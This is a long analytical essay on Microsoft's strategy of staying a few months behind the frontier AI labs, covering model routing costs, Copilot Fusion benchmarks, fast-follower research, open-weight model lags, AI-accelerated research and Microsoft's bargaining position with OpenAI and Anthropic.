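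Checking can use up a lot of this. At 25 cents, GitHub's estimate for its lightest AI code review, the average rises to 55 cents. The tasks that escalate are also likely to be harder than average, and harder tasks usually take more tokens. If they cost the strong model $2 each instead of $1, the average rises to 80 cents, and the saving has shrunk from 70 percent to 20. (This assumes that the strong model's average over all tasks is still $1.)

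Microsoft's own benchmark figures are less favourable than the example. MAI-Code-2-Flash cost 5.2 cents a task and failed 39 percent of the time on three coding benchmarks. If a free, perfectly accurate check sent every failed task to GPT-6.1 Sol, at 76 cents each, the average cost would be about 35 cents a task, a little under half the cost of using Sol alone. Everyday programming is probably easier than these benchmarks, so fewer tasks would need Sol.

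### Errors that the check misses

A check that misses errors makes routing look cheaper than it is. Suppose the cheap model gets 75 percent of tasks right, and the strong model gets those right plus 60 percent of the rest, for a total of 90 percent. The table shows what happens when the check misses some of the cheap model's errors. It excludes the cost of the check itself.

| Cheap model's errors that the check misses | Tasks escalated | Average cost | Success rate | Failure cost above which the strong model alone is better |
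| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | $0.30 | 90% | None |
| One in five | 20% | $0.25 | 87% | $25 |
| Half | 12.5% | $0.175 | 82.5% | $11 |
| All | 0% | $0.05 | 75% | About $6 |

A router costs less to run when its check misses more errors, so a company that judged routers by spending alone would prefer the one that missed the most. The company needs to measure cost per successful task, which means finding out later which of the accepted answers were wrong.

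The opposite mistake, rejecting good work, costs money without lowering quality. If the check in the second row also rejected a fifth of the cheap model's correct answers, another 15 percent of tasks would escalate and the average cost would rise from 25 to 40 cents, still well below $1. When the strong model costs 20 times as much as the cheap one, a buyer can afford a fairly strict check, and should probably use one where failures are expensive.

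### What Microsoft has moved to its own models

Microsoft was choosing models automatically before it had competitive ones of its own. *Microsoft's deal with OpenAI in question* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Microsoft added a selector to its code editor, Visual Studio Code, that favoured Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 over OpenAI's GPT-5 for most users. By April 2026, Microsoft was telling investors that it was building its own models partly to reduce the cost of running its products. Its MAI models were already generating images in Bing and PowerPoint.

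The larger change came in July 2026, when Nadella said Microsoft was moving work from partners' models to MAI models. *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*, an article on Developpez.com, lists GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook as the first products, with Copilot Chat and PowerPoint to follow. ITPro quotes Nadella as writing that MAI models outperformed general frontier models "in many use-cases while using a fraction of the tokens". He said Microsoft tests models separately for each product and adjusts them until they reach the right balance of quality and cost.

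*Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic in July. Microsoft used MAI for selected tasks where it cost less or where customers' data had to stay in a particular place.

The published results are mostly Microsoft's own:

| Product | Quality | Cost or efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
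| Excel, June | Comparable to GPT-5.4 on public and private benchmarks | Up to 10 times as efficient |
| Excel, July | On par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks | "Significantly lower cost" |
| GitHub Copilot, July | Higher rates of code acceptance | 10 percent lower median token use |
| Security, July | Better than Anthropic's Mythos, when combined with Microsoft's security harness | Half the cost |

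The first row comes from Microsoft's Build keynote, and the others come from its July earnings call. Microsoft published a transcript of the call, and *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) also covers it. Microsoft AI had made the July claim about Excel a few days earlier and said the claim was based on the live product.

Between June and July, Microsoft switched to a newer rival model in its Excel comparison but narrowed its claim to "the most common tasks". The narrower claim suits a product that routes tasks between models, because a stronger model can handle the rest. It also means the Excel results don't show that the MAI model could fully replace GPT-5.6.

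The acceptance rate in GitHub Copilot, which measures how often developers keep the code a model suggests, is harder to interpret because it depends on what they ask for. If Copilot gives MAI-Code-1-Flash the simpler requests, developers will accept more of its code even if it is no better than the alternatives. Comparing the models fairly would require giving them the same mix of requests, for instance by assigning some at random.

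### When the strong model is nearly free

The prices that matter to Microsoft's router are those Microsoft itself pays, which customers don't see. *Microsoft’s Copilot evolving to ‘a Costco of AI’* (Parekh, 2026) relays The Information's account of how Charles Lamanna, who runs Office and Copilot, changed the mix of models. In summer 2025, customers were complaining about Copilot's work in Excel and PowerPoint, and Lamanna proposed paying for Anthropic's models. The proposal met resistance because Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models at no extra charge.

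Lamanna's teams later built a router, based on an in-house language model, that picks the cheapest model able to do the task without a loss of quality. Most Office users now let it choose. As OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's, he also moved more of Copilot's agent work to OpenAI's models, which Microsoft can use without paying a fee each time. Microsoft was still on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot, or roughly $67 for each of about 30 million corporate users.

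Microsoft therefore saves a lot when an MAI model replaces one of Anthropic's, but less when it replaces one of OpenAI's. Microsoft pays no fee for OpenAI's models, but it has to run them on its own scarce chips, so a smaller model still helps. Suleyman said in July that Microsoft had cut GPU costs by 50 to 90 percent in many cases, which suggests the savings on chips can be large. But because OpenAI's models cost Microsoft only the computing, an MAI model has to be much smaller or more efficient to be worth using instead.

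Routing also lets Microsoft switch models when one is unavailable or refuses a request. Nadella told investors that "every model is substitutable" because Microsoft keeps the harness, memory and context separate from any one family of models. Millward reports Nadella's example of a security team that needs several models because one may refuse to help. Nadella also said that the number of customers using models from more than one provider had grown fivefold since the start of 2026.

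### How well Copilot Fusion performs

GitHub compared HydraFusion with Claude Opus 5 on three coding benchmarks, with every model set to medium reasoning. It counted the cost of all the models used in a task, including reviews, retries and escalations. Later tests compared Copilot Fusion Max, the highest of the product's three effort levels, with newer rivals.

| Test | Compared with | Difference in score | Difference in cost |
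| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | Opus 5 | +4.9 points | −67% |
| CheckpointBench | Opus 5 | −0.1 points | −65% |
| DeepSWE | Opus 5 | −1.5 points | −36% |
| Coding Agent Index v2.0 | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | About −2 points | −51% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Opus 5.5 | +5.4 points | −57% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Fable 5.2 | +5.4 points | −88% |

The saving was smallest on DeepSWE, which GitHub describes as the more demanding test of work across a repository. The cost formula predicts this, because a cheap model can finish fewer tasks when they are harder.

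The first three rows probably overstate HydraFusion's performance, because GitHub tuned its routing rules on those same benchmarks and reported the best configuration. It used beam search, which tries many variations and keeps developing the most promising ones. This can easily produce rules that work better on the test tasks than on new tasks.

The fourth row is more convincing because the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the tests independently. Franzen (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* that Fusion Max scored 60 at $5.59 a task, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored about 62 with Opus 5.5 at $11.42. Fusion led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of one of the three benchmarks GitHub had used for tuning, but lost 51 to 56 on FrontierCode, which wasn't one of them. Overfitting would produce this pattern,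 but two benchmarks are too few to establish that it occurred.

The two-point difference in overall score may not mean much. In an earlier study of Copilot's harness, GitHub found that repeated runs on benchmarks like these vary enough to account for small gaps between systems. If the gap is real, and each index point means one more success per hundred tasks, Opus 5.5 would be worth its extra $5.83 a task if a failure cost more than about $290. But a rival router, Devin Fusion, also scored 62 at $8.00 a task, $2.41 more than Copilot Fusion. That extra $2.41 would be worth paying if a failure cost more than about $120.

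The routers seem to have saved money by using fewer tokens rather than cheaper ones. Fusion used 7.2 million tokens a task, about half as many as Claude Code with Opus 5.5, and cost about half as much. Both systems cost just under 80 cents per million tokens on average, as did Devin Fusion. This makes the result weaker evidence for handing work to cheap models than it first appears.

Fusion's results are also weak evidence for MAI, because the four models that Franzen says Artificial Analysis identified in Fusion's pool all come from Anthropic or OpenAI. On 17 November, GitHub added MAI-Code-2 to Fusion Standard, the level for everyday coding. The new models for the High and Max levels were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. GitHub evidently sees MAI-Code-2 as a model for ordinary work, which fits the strategy, but Fusion's best scores show how well Microsoft can combine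 other companies' models.

Microsoft's executives usually quote larger savings than the 51 percent Artificial Analysis measured. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports that they told investors Fusion cost up to 77 percent less. According to Franzen, that was the largest saving in GitHub's own tests on DeepSWE. The independent estimate is a better guide to the average saving, at least for tasks as hard as those in the index.

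Routers also need upkeep, since the best choice of model changes whenever a new one comes out. Sakana AI, which makes a competing system called Fugu, says it continually updates its pool of models and retrains the software that coordinates them. A customer can leave this work to Microsoft, but then has to trust Microsoft's choices.

### Getting a weaker model without knowing it

Users who let a router choose the model may get a weaker one than they think they are paying for. Microsoft has a motive to let this happen in Office, where many customers pay a fixed price per user and Microsoft keeps whatever it saves on models. The motive is weaker in Copilot Fusion, where customers pay the standard rate for each model it uses, so they save money when it picks a cheaper one.

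Customers keep some control, since administrators can see which models Fusion draws on and block any of them, and developers can still pick a single model themselves. But the model they pick may not answer every request. Quartz (2026) reported in July that, according to Anthropic's support pages, an earlier version of Fable might pass some requests to the current one, including certain questions about developing large models.

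People also choose models badly. In GitHub's launch notes, an AT&T engineer says developers there would switch to a powerful model for a complex task and then forget to switch back. GitHub chose which customer to quote, but the account is plausible, and the habit wastes money.

A customer can't learn from these replies, or from the model's name, how often the router accepts a wrong answer from a weaker model. HydraFusion records the role, outcome and cost of each model it calls, so GitHub has much of the information it would need to report how often tasks escalate. GitHub could estimate missed errors by having a stronger model or a person recheck a random sample of the accepted answers. If Microsoft published both rates for its products, the objection would be much weaker.

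### Recognising hard tasks

It can be difficult to tell in advance which tasks are hard. For example, a user might ask why two totals in a spreadsheet don't match, and the request would look the same whether the cause was a typing error or a fault in the company's accounts.

A cascade largely avoids this problem because it doesn't have to predict anything. In the first example, a router that always identified the quarter of tasks that need the strong model would cost 0.75 × $0.05 + 0.25 × $1 = $0.2875 a task, compared with $0.30 for the cascade. That router would save little more than a cent a task, though it would also avoid the time lost on failed first attempts.

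The cascade still has to detect failures afterwards, which is easy when a program crashes and much harder when a financial summary reads well but omits an important debt. A reviewer from a different model family may help, since it is less likely to make the same mistake. But if only a frontier model can detect the omission, the customer has to pay for a frontier model to check every task.

Long jobs are harder still, because a task can start out easy and become difficult halfway through. GitHub advised users of the HydraFusion preview to begin with well-defined tasks that fit in a single prompt, and said it would turn to longer sessions next.

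A buyer can partly avoid these problems by sorting tasks according to the cost of a failure, which is often easier to judge than difficulty. A change to a payment system is risky even if it looks simple. If the buyer uses the check in the table that misses one error in five, any task where a failure would cost more than $25 should go straight to the strong model.

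## Whether the leaders stay within reach

A company can send its hardest tasks to someone else's model only while someone else is willing to sell one. Microsoft's case for staying a few months behind therefore depends on how the rest of the industry develops. It makes three assumptions about that:

- Rivals match each of the leaders' advances within months.
- Most buyers can therefore swap one model for another without losing much.
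- No lab gains an advantage that compounds, meaning a lead that helps it build a larger lead.

If these are right, being first is worth little. But if a lead can compound, a company that is six months behind now could later be years behind, however cheap its models are.

### Nadella's argument

Nadella told Semafor on 21 October 2026 that the frontier labs are "magical businesses" but that AI is "not an industry where your initial success means anything" (Neely, 2026, *The case for coming second*). Neely, who advises companies on AI, reasons that if rivals keep matching each other, models become interchangeable, and the money goes to whoever owns the customer relationship, the data and the workflow. Microsoft already has all of these through its business software.

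A month earlier, on the All-In podcast, Nadella had compared AI models to databases. In 凤凰网's partial Chinese transcript, he likens closed models to Windows and to SQL Server, Microsoft's database, and open-weight models to Linux, PostgreSQL and MySQL, the free alternatives that limited what Microsoft could charge. He thought this competition was healthy, because companies that build applications couldn't survive if the model makers took all the profit. InternetUA's *Сатья Наделла про майбутнє AI та нову еру Microsoft* (2026) similarly describes value moving from the models to applications and the software that coordinates them.

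The database comparison works better for prices than for interchangeability. Free databases held prices down, but moving a large company's data between databases is slow and risky, and Microsoft went on selling SQL Server for decades. On the podcast, Nadella also asked for standards that would make it easier to switch models, which suggests that models aren't yet interchangeable. For example, he wants different families of models to be able to share a KV cache, the stored intermediate results that save a model from processing the same text twice.

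He suggested a useful test in which a customer replaces the underlying model and reruns its own evaluations. If the results collapse, the customer depends too much on one supplier.

Nadella has held roughly this view for some time. In November 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, he said that a model company may suffer a "winner's curse", doing the hard work of innovation only for others to copy it. His warning in June 2026 is harder to reconcile with this view. Moore (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*, reports that he compared the spread of AI to the early years of globalisation. Perhaps he meant that model makers as a group could take profits from other industries. But if their models were interchangeable, competition should stop them from keeping much of that profit.

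Neely points out that Nadella's scepticism about the labs also suits Microsoft. That doesn't make Nadella wrong, but it's a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

### What happens to companies that go first

A first-mover advantage is the extra profit a company earns because it entered a market before its competitors. A fast follower gives up that advantage on purpose, hoping to enter soon afterwards with a cheaper or better-suited product.

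*First-Mover Advantages*, a 1988 review of theory and evidence by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, identifies three main ways a pioneer can profit: it can keep a technological lead, acquire scarce assets before others want them, or win customers who then find it costly to switch. But followers can copy the pioneer for less than it spent, wait until it is clear what customers want, and exploit changes in technology that the pioneer is slow to respond to. The review cites research by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues, who found that imitators spent on average about 65 percent as much as the innovator, and that rivals copied 60 percent of the patented innovations in the sample within four years.

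Nadella's figure of 5 to 20 percent would mean a far bigger saving than Mansfield's imitators made, although Nadella was describing a weaker product rather than a copy.

In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis suspected that earlier studies had exaggerated the benefits of going first, because those studies left out companies that had failed and often relied on the survivors to say whether they had been pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They compared pioneers, the first companies to sell in a category, with early leaders, the companies that had the largest market share when the category began to grow quickly.

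| Outcome | Pioneers | Early leaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market when studied | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. Most pioneers ended up behind another company, so going first is not enough to stay ahead.

However, Nadella's remark was about initial *success*, which seems to have mattered a great deal for the early leaders, since more than half of them still led. OpenAI looks more like an early leader than a forgotten pioneer, because ChatGPT brought AI chatbots to a mass market. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pioneers, since Golder and Tellis picked the early leaders for having already done well. The early leaders also arrived 13 years late, so it's hard to learn much from them about a six-month delay.

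Microsoft's own recent history fits Nadella's remark better. According to Fortune's *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (2026), Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI gave it an early lead, but this wasn't enough to keep it in first place.

### Teams and Windows Phone

Microsoft has often followed other companies into a market, with very different results. Slack, a workplace chat service, launched in February 2014, and Microsoft released its competitor, Teams, in March 2017. By July 2019 Microsoft counted more than 13 million daily users for Teams, while Slack had last reported about 10 million. Apple released the iPhone in June 2007, and Microsoft answered with Windows Phone in late 2010. Windows Phone's share of worldwide smartphone sales peaked at less than 4 percent. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business to try to rescue Windows Phone, then took a $7.6 billion write-off in 2015.

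Microsoft was a little over three years late both times, so the length of the lag can't explain the difference. Who the customers were and what they already had mattered more. Microsoft added Teams at no extra charge to the subscriptions of companies that already paid for Office. A company could move all its staff to Teams at once, and it was useful straight away without software from anyone else.

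Phone buyers had no such reason to choose Microsoft. They wanted apps, and developers wrote apps for the phones most people had, so the iPhone and Google's Android kept pulling further ahead. Android was also free to phone makers, while Microsoft at first charged them for Windows Phone.

Copilot is in much the same position inside Office as Teams was. Most users let Microsoft choose the model, and they may not care who made it as long as it works. MAI models have much less of an advantage on Foundry or OpenRouter, where a developer can pick a competitor's model just as easily.

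Regulation and AI agents could both weaken the advantage that Office gives Copilot. After a complaint from Slack, Microsoft promised the European Commission in 2025 that it would sell cheaper versions of Office without Teams. eWeek's *Satya Nadella Debates the Future of Microsoft (and AI)* reports that Nadella's interviewers argued in November 2025 that future AI agents could use any software and move data freely between programs, which would make close integration with Office irrelevant. Nadella replied that Microsoft was building a business selling infrastructure for agents. That is a reasonable answer for Microsoft as a whole, but it doesn't give customers a reason to choose an MAI model.

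### How quickly followers catch up

Recent leads among the top labs have been short. Eight days after Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable's record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But OpenAI and Anthropic both spend enormous amounts on research, so their race is weak evidence about whether a company that wants to spend a fifth as much can keep up.

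Developers of open-weight models are a better comparison because they generally have less computing power than the frontier labs. Several groups have measured how far behind they are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. Epoch AI averaged the lag on its index since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) looked only at cybersecurity. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared eight benchmarks with private questions to nine with public ones.

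| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Dborin, average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
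| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Almost all of these lags are under a year, so the claim that rivals catch up within months holds up fairly well. The main reason for doubt is the private benchmarks. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores probably make followers look closer than they are.

The lag doesn't seem to be disappearing either. In June, Dborin fitted a straight line to the lag on one index, which projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe the projection, because the average lag across all 18 benchmarks had stayed flat. On that date, Raschka's comparison still put Kimi three months behind.

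One could make a similar forecast from Mozilla's figures. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). For open-weight models, task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's example is a good reason not to count on that.

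The capability gap can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points, and 8 points in four months is a pace of 24 points a year, well above the 14 points a year that Epoch had fitted to the frontier since 2024. A few large jumps could distort these averages, though.

These developers may also be a poor guide to MAI because American labs and officials have accused some of them, including Moonshot, of distilling American models. If distillation accounts for much of their speed, Microsoft can't expect to match it with models it trains without distilling from other companies' models.

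The leaders have also slowed themselves down. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would start its next large training run later than planned. Postponing a release narrows the gap customers see, but the lab can keep using the model internally, whereas postponing training gives rivals time to catch up. Microsoft can't rely on either kind of delay, since the labs could speed up again whenever they liked.

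### When a few months were enough

Even if rivals catch up within months, buyers might still care a lot about those months, and Nadella himself has given the best example.

GitHub Copilot was an early leader among AI coding tools. *'AI-first product building is unforgiving', says Satya Nadella* (Constantin, 2026) reports Nadella's account of what happened next. The start-up Cursor built a strong agent mode, which Microsoft matched. Then Anthropic's better model made it practical to give an agent whole jobs from the command line, as users do with Claude Code, and Microsoft could not respond quickly. Within about six months, Nadella said, the code editor "kind of faded away". He added that when models improve in sudden jumps, "the form factor has to change quickly".

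Six months is also the longest lag he was prepared to accept at DealBook a few weeks later. The Claude Code episode suggests that such a lag can matter very little for years and then cause a company to lose its lead in an important product.

But a better MAI model might not have helped. Copilot users could already choose Anthropic's models when Claude Code appeared in February 2025, and GitHub didn't release a public preview of its own command-line agent until September. So Microsoft had access to suitable models but was slow to build the product. This looks like one of the weaknesses that Lieberman and Montgomery found in pioneers, which can be reluctant to abandon a successful product. Nadella drew a similar lesson when he warned against being "in love with what you built."

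The episode therefore counts less against trailing the leaders on models and more against the idea that access to other companies' models is enough. Anthropic could develop Claude Code and its model together and knew what the model could do before anyone else, while a company that gets the model on release day starts later.

The newsletter Interconnects argues more generally that models are not interchangeable. Once an open-weight model can do a task, the price of that task falls dramatically. But the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up", and many people keep paying for the most intelligent model. On this view, models are interchangeable for work that AI could already do last year. Nadella would probably accept much of this, since he told All-In that models' capabilities are already far ahead of what companies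 have adopted. A company still learning to automate its invoices mainly needs a model that can do last year's tasks.

### AI that helps to build AI

The most important of the three assumptions is that no lab's lead will compound, and it is the hardest to test. If AI models can do AI research, the lab with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports, citing a securities filing, that engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

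If Claude finished its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), not 45 times. The calculation is crude, because Claude presumably helps with much of the other 74 percent too, but it illustrates why a lab can automate a lot of its work before progress speeds up much. The increase from 1 to 26 percent in six months is a bigger threat to a follower than the 26 percent itself.

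According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

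A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October report probably deserves more weight, because it included measurements and his remark didn't. A lot may also have changed in the meantime. OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster since February, although AI research assistants may not be the cause.

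Even if AI speeds up research, the leaders may not pull away, because their followers may speed up too. Suppose a follower starts six months, or 7 points, behind a leader, and both improve by 14 points a year until AI doubles their pace.

| Who speeds up | Gap after one year | Lag after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 7 points | 6 months |
| Both at once | 7 points | 3 months |
| The leader now, the follower six months later | 14 points | 6 months |
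| Only the leader | 21 points | 9 months |

In the last case the lag keeps growing, by another six months every year.

Microsoft has a good chance of avoiding the last case for now. Its researchers can use the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, subject to any terms that restrict using them to build competitors, and its licence gives it fuller rights to OpenAI's models. The leaders' private advantage is whatever their unreleased models can do that their released ones can't. This advantage could grow quickly if they waited longer to release their best models.

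Computing power is a more serious difficulty, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on. In Tadepalli's model, while people do the research, a follower with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute moves at 35 percent of the leader's speed. If AI did all the labour and the follower could run only a tenth as many AI researchers, it would move at 10 percent of the leader's speed. Following the leaders on a small budget would then work much less well than it does today. Microsoft could give its own research far more chips, but it would then lose the saving that Nadella says makes the lag acceptable.

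A lead could also grow as more people use a lab's models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs might gain a lasting technical advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A lab with more users would get more feedback. In their 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel put a stronger version to Nadella, in which copies of one model learn every job in the economy and pool what they have learned. Nadella agreed that a single model that saw all the data, kept learning and was deployed everywhere would settle the contest, but he didn't expect any one model to be that dominant. He pointed out that programmers already used several.

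The leaders have stayed within reach so far, and the close race between OpenAI and Anthropic supports Nadella's argument. But the argument depends on a forecast that this will continue. Neely warns that a fast follower can wait too long, and that if one lab pulls decisively ahead, companies that built on other people's models will have to negotiate from a weak position. They might also find out late, because a lab doesn't have to announce that its internal research has accelerated.

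### When following is too easy

If cheap models can stay within a few months of the leaders, Microsoft's problem is instead that other companies can follow too. Some of them publish their models' weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Developers of open-weight models have been trying to catch up with the leading models since at least 2023, when Meta released Llama-2-70B. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, considers it the first open model to come close. Mozilla reported that by September 2026 the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60 percent as much. Microsoft is offering a similar discount with MAI-Code-2, whose list price per token is half that of GPT-6.1 Sol.

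Some open-weight models are far cheaper than that. The host of All-In estimated that a million output tokens cost $50 from OpenAI but between 15 and 60 cents from DeepSeek. At its list price of $5, MAI-Code-2 would cost at least eight times as much as DeepSeek's model. These figures are rough, and cheaper tokens don't guarantee a cheaper result, but a customer who mainly wants to save money has good reason to look beyond Microsoft. Interconnects expects open models to gain ground especially in repetitive automation, the kind of high-volume work Microsoft sells its smaller models for.

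MAI offers corporate customers a clearer record of what went into its models than many open-weight developers do, and a large company to hold responsible if something goes wrong. When the podcast Latent Space asked about Microsoft's training strategy in June, the first answer was "a great lineage", meaning this kind of record. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. Microsoft hasn't published its full dataset either, but it has described how it built the dataset. These advantages could matter a lot to a bank or a hospital. They will matter less to many other buyers, and Microsoft itself built its Decision models on Alibaba's and Google's open weights.

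Customisation is a weaker selling point. According to 许, Nadella told the Stanford class that a company that only uses general models risks losing its value and should train models on its own data and private tests. He presented MAI models as weights that companies could license for this purpose. But he also encouraged companies to bring in frontier and open-weight models, and a customer can already fine-tune an open-weight model without Microsoft's permission. Microsoft can still earn money from the tools and computing, whichever model the customer picks.

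Some Western companies and governments won't use Chinese models, which rules out Kimi. If Amazon's Ergo is their best alternative, the open models available to them are almost six months behind, and MAI can compete without being especially close to the frontier.

Microsoft's best advantage is probably bundling, which also helped Teams. Someone who uses an MAI model inside Excel isn't comparing it with Kimi. But that advantage comes from owning Excel, so Microsoft could put an adapted open-weight model there instead and save the cost of pretraining. The case for building its own base model then has to be about control. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer before deciding against it. Developers can also stop publishing weights whenever they like, as Alibaba has already done with some of its strongest models. Microsoft could keep using the versions it had, but they would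 fall further behind every month, and it would need its own researchers to improve them.

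## What the strategy means for Microsoft's position

Having its own base model gives Microsoft an alternative when it negotiates with OpenAI and Anthropic. But it still relies on their models for its hardest tasks, and both labs compete with it for customers by selling directly to the companies that use Copilot.

### Bargaining with the labs

Ehsan argues that MAI-Base-2, the large base model Microsoft announced in October, limits OpenAI's bargaining power, while Microsoft's stake in OpenAI continues to bring revenue to Azure. When Copilot answers with an MAI model, Microsoft keeps the margin it would otherwise pay a partner. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors in July that using a wider range of models was "a margin improvement opportunity".

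How much bargaining power the strategy gives Microsoft depends on the task. A lab can charge at most the cost of using MAI plus what its own model's better results are worth to the buyer.

If a failure costs $100, Microsoft's own test results imply that Anthropic could charge up to $2.10 more for Claude Opus 5.5 than MAI-Code-2 costs on an average coding task. On a task like those in SWE-Atlas, where MAI-Code-2 did worst, Anthropic could charge up to $14.40 more. If only the frontier model can do a task, its developer could charge close to the task's full value. MAI therefore helps Microsoft negotiate mainly over tasks that its own models can do nearly as well as the labs' models.

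In bargaining with Anthropic, Microsoft's stronger threat is to use OpenAI's models, which are about as capable and which it can use without paying a fee. MAI adds to that threat only where it is cheaper to run than OpenAI's models or better at the job. In bargaining with OpenAI, MAI matters less for now because Microsoft's licence runs through 2032. MAI mainly protects Microsoft after the licence ends, though the two companies have rewritten their terms twice since October 2025 and could do so again before then.

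OpenAI is also a very large customer. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, the company's results for the quarter to 30 September 2026, lists $677 billion of commercial remaining performance obligation, meaning signed contracts that Microsoft has yet to deliver and count as revenue. That was about $286 billion, or 73 percent, more than a year earlier. In the same 12 months, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. If Microsoft counts all of that commitment, OpenAI accounts for most of the growth in its order book. A serious dispute could therefore threaten both those orders and Microsoft's supply of OpenAI models.

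### If a supplier changes its terms

A price rise would probably do the least damage. Microsoft was on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot. If Anthropic raised its prices by half and Microsoft changed nothing, the extra $1 billion a year would be about half a percent of Microsoft's operating income, which was $45.9 billion in the September quarter. If Microsoft moved half of the work elsewhere, its bill from Anthropic would fall to $1.5 billion, plus the cost of running the replacement models. Customers who pay for each token, as GitHub's do, would bear more of a price rise.

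A lab withholding its best model would be worse for Microsoft. The licence would make this hard for OpenAI, but Microsoft has no known right to Anthropic's models beyond what Anthropic agrees to sell. Anthropic would give up a lot of revenue by refusing to supply Copilot. It could more easily give its own products a head start of a few weeks or months.

The harm would then depend on how well OpenAI's models could replace Claude. In mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, so Copilot would have lost little general ability. Coding customers might have noticed a bigger difference. Earlier in the autumn, the best Claude model scored 167 in software engineering and GPT-6 Astra scored 164, a gap of about two and a half months at the usual pace of progress. MAI couldn't have filled that gap, and customers who cared about it could have bought Claude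 Code from Anthropic instead. Losing those customers would have been worse for Microsoft than losing the model.

A pause is different because it affects all of a lab's customers. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and it would not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improved. Copilot doesn't get worse, since it can keep using the Claude models it already has, and Microsoft doesn't fall behind competitors that also buy from Anthropic.

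Microsoft may even gain as a model builder. Six weeks is most of the two-month lag that Suleyman estimated, so if Anthropic lost the full six weeks and MAI kept its own pace, MAI's lag behind Anthropic would shrink considerably. But Anthropic could still improve its models in other ways during a pretraining delay, so the real effect would be smaller.

A long pause by both suppliers at once would be dangerous for Microsoft, because it couldn't get around the pause by routing work from one to the other. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so each lab held something back within about two months. The two episodes didn't overlap, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If they had overlapped, Microsoft would have had no new frontier model to sell, and its customers would have had more reason to look at Google's.

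### What the October results show

Microsoft's sales don't seem to have suffered from its lag. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) gives Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars, which Microsoft disclosed for the first time. The other figures below come from the company's results.

| Quarter to 30 September 2026 | Amount | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total revenue | $92.3 billion | 19% |
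| Operating income | $45.9 billion | 21% |
| Microsoft Cloud revenue | $63.9 billion | 30% |
| Azure revenue | $33.2 billion | 48% |

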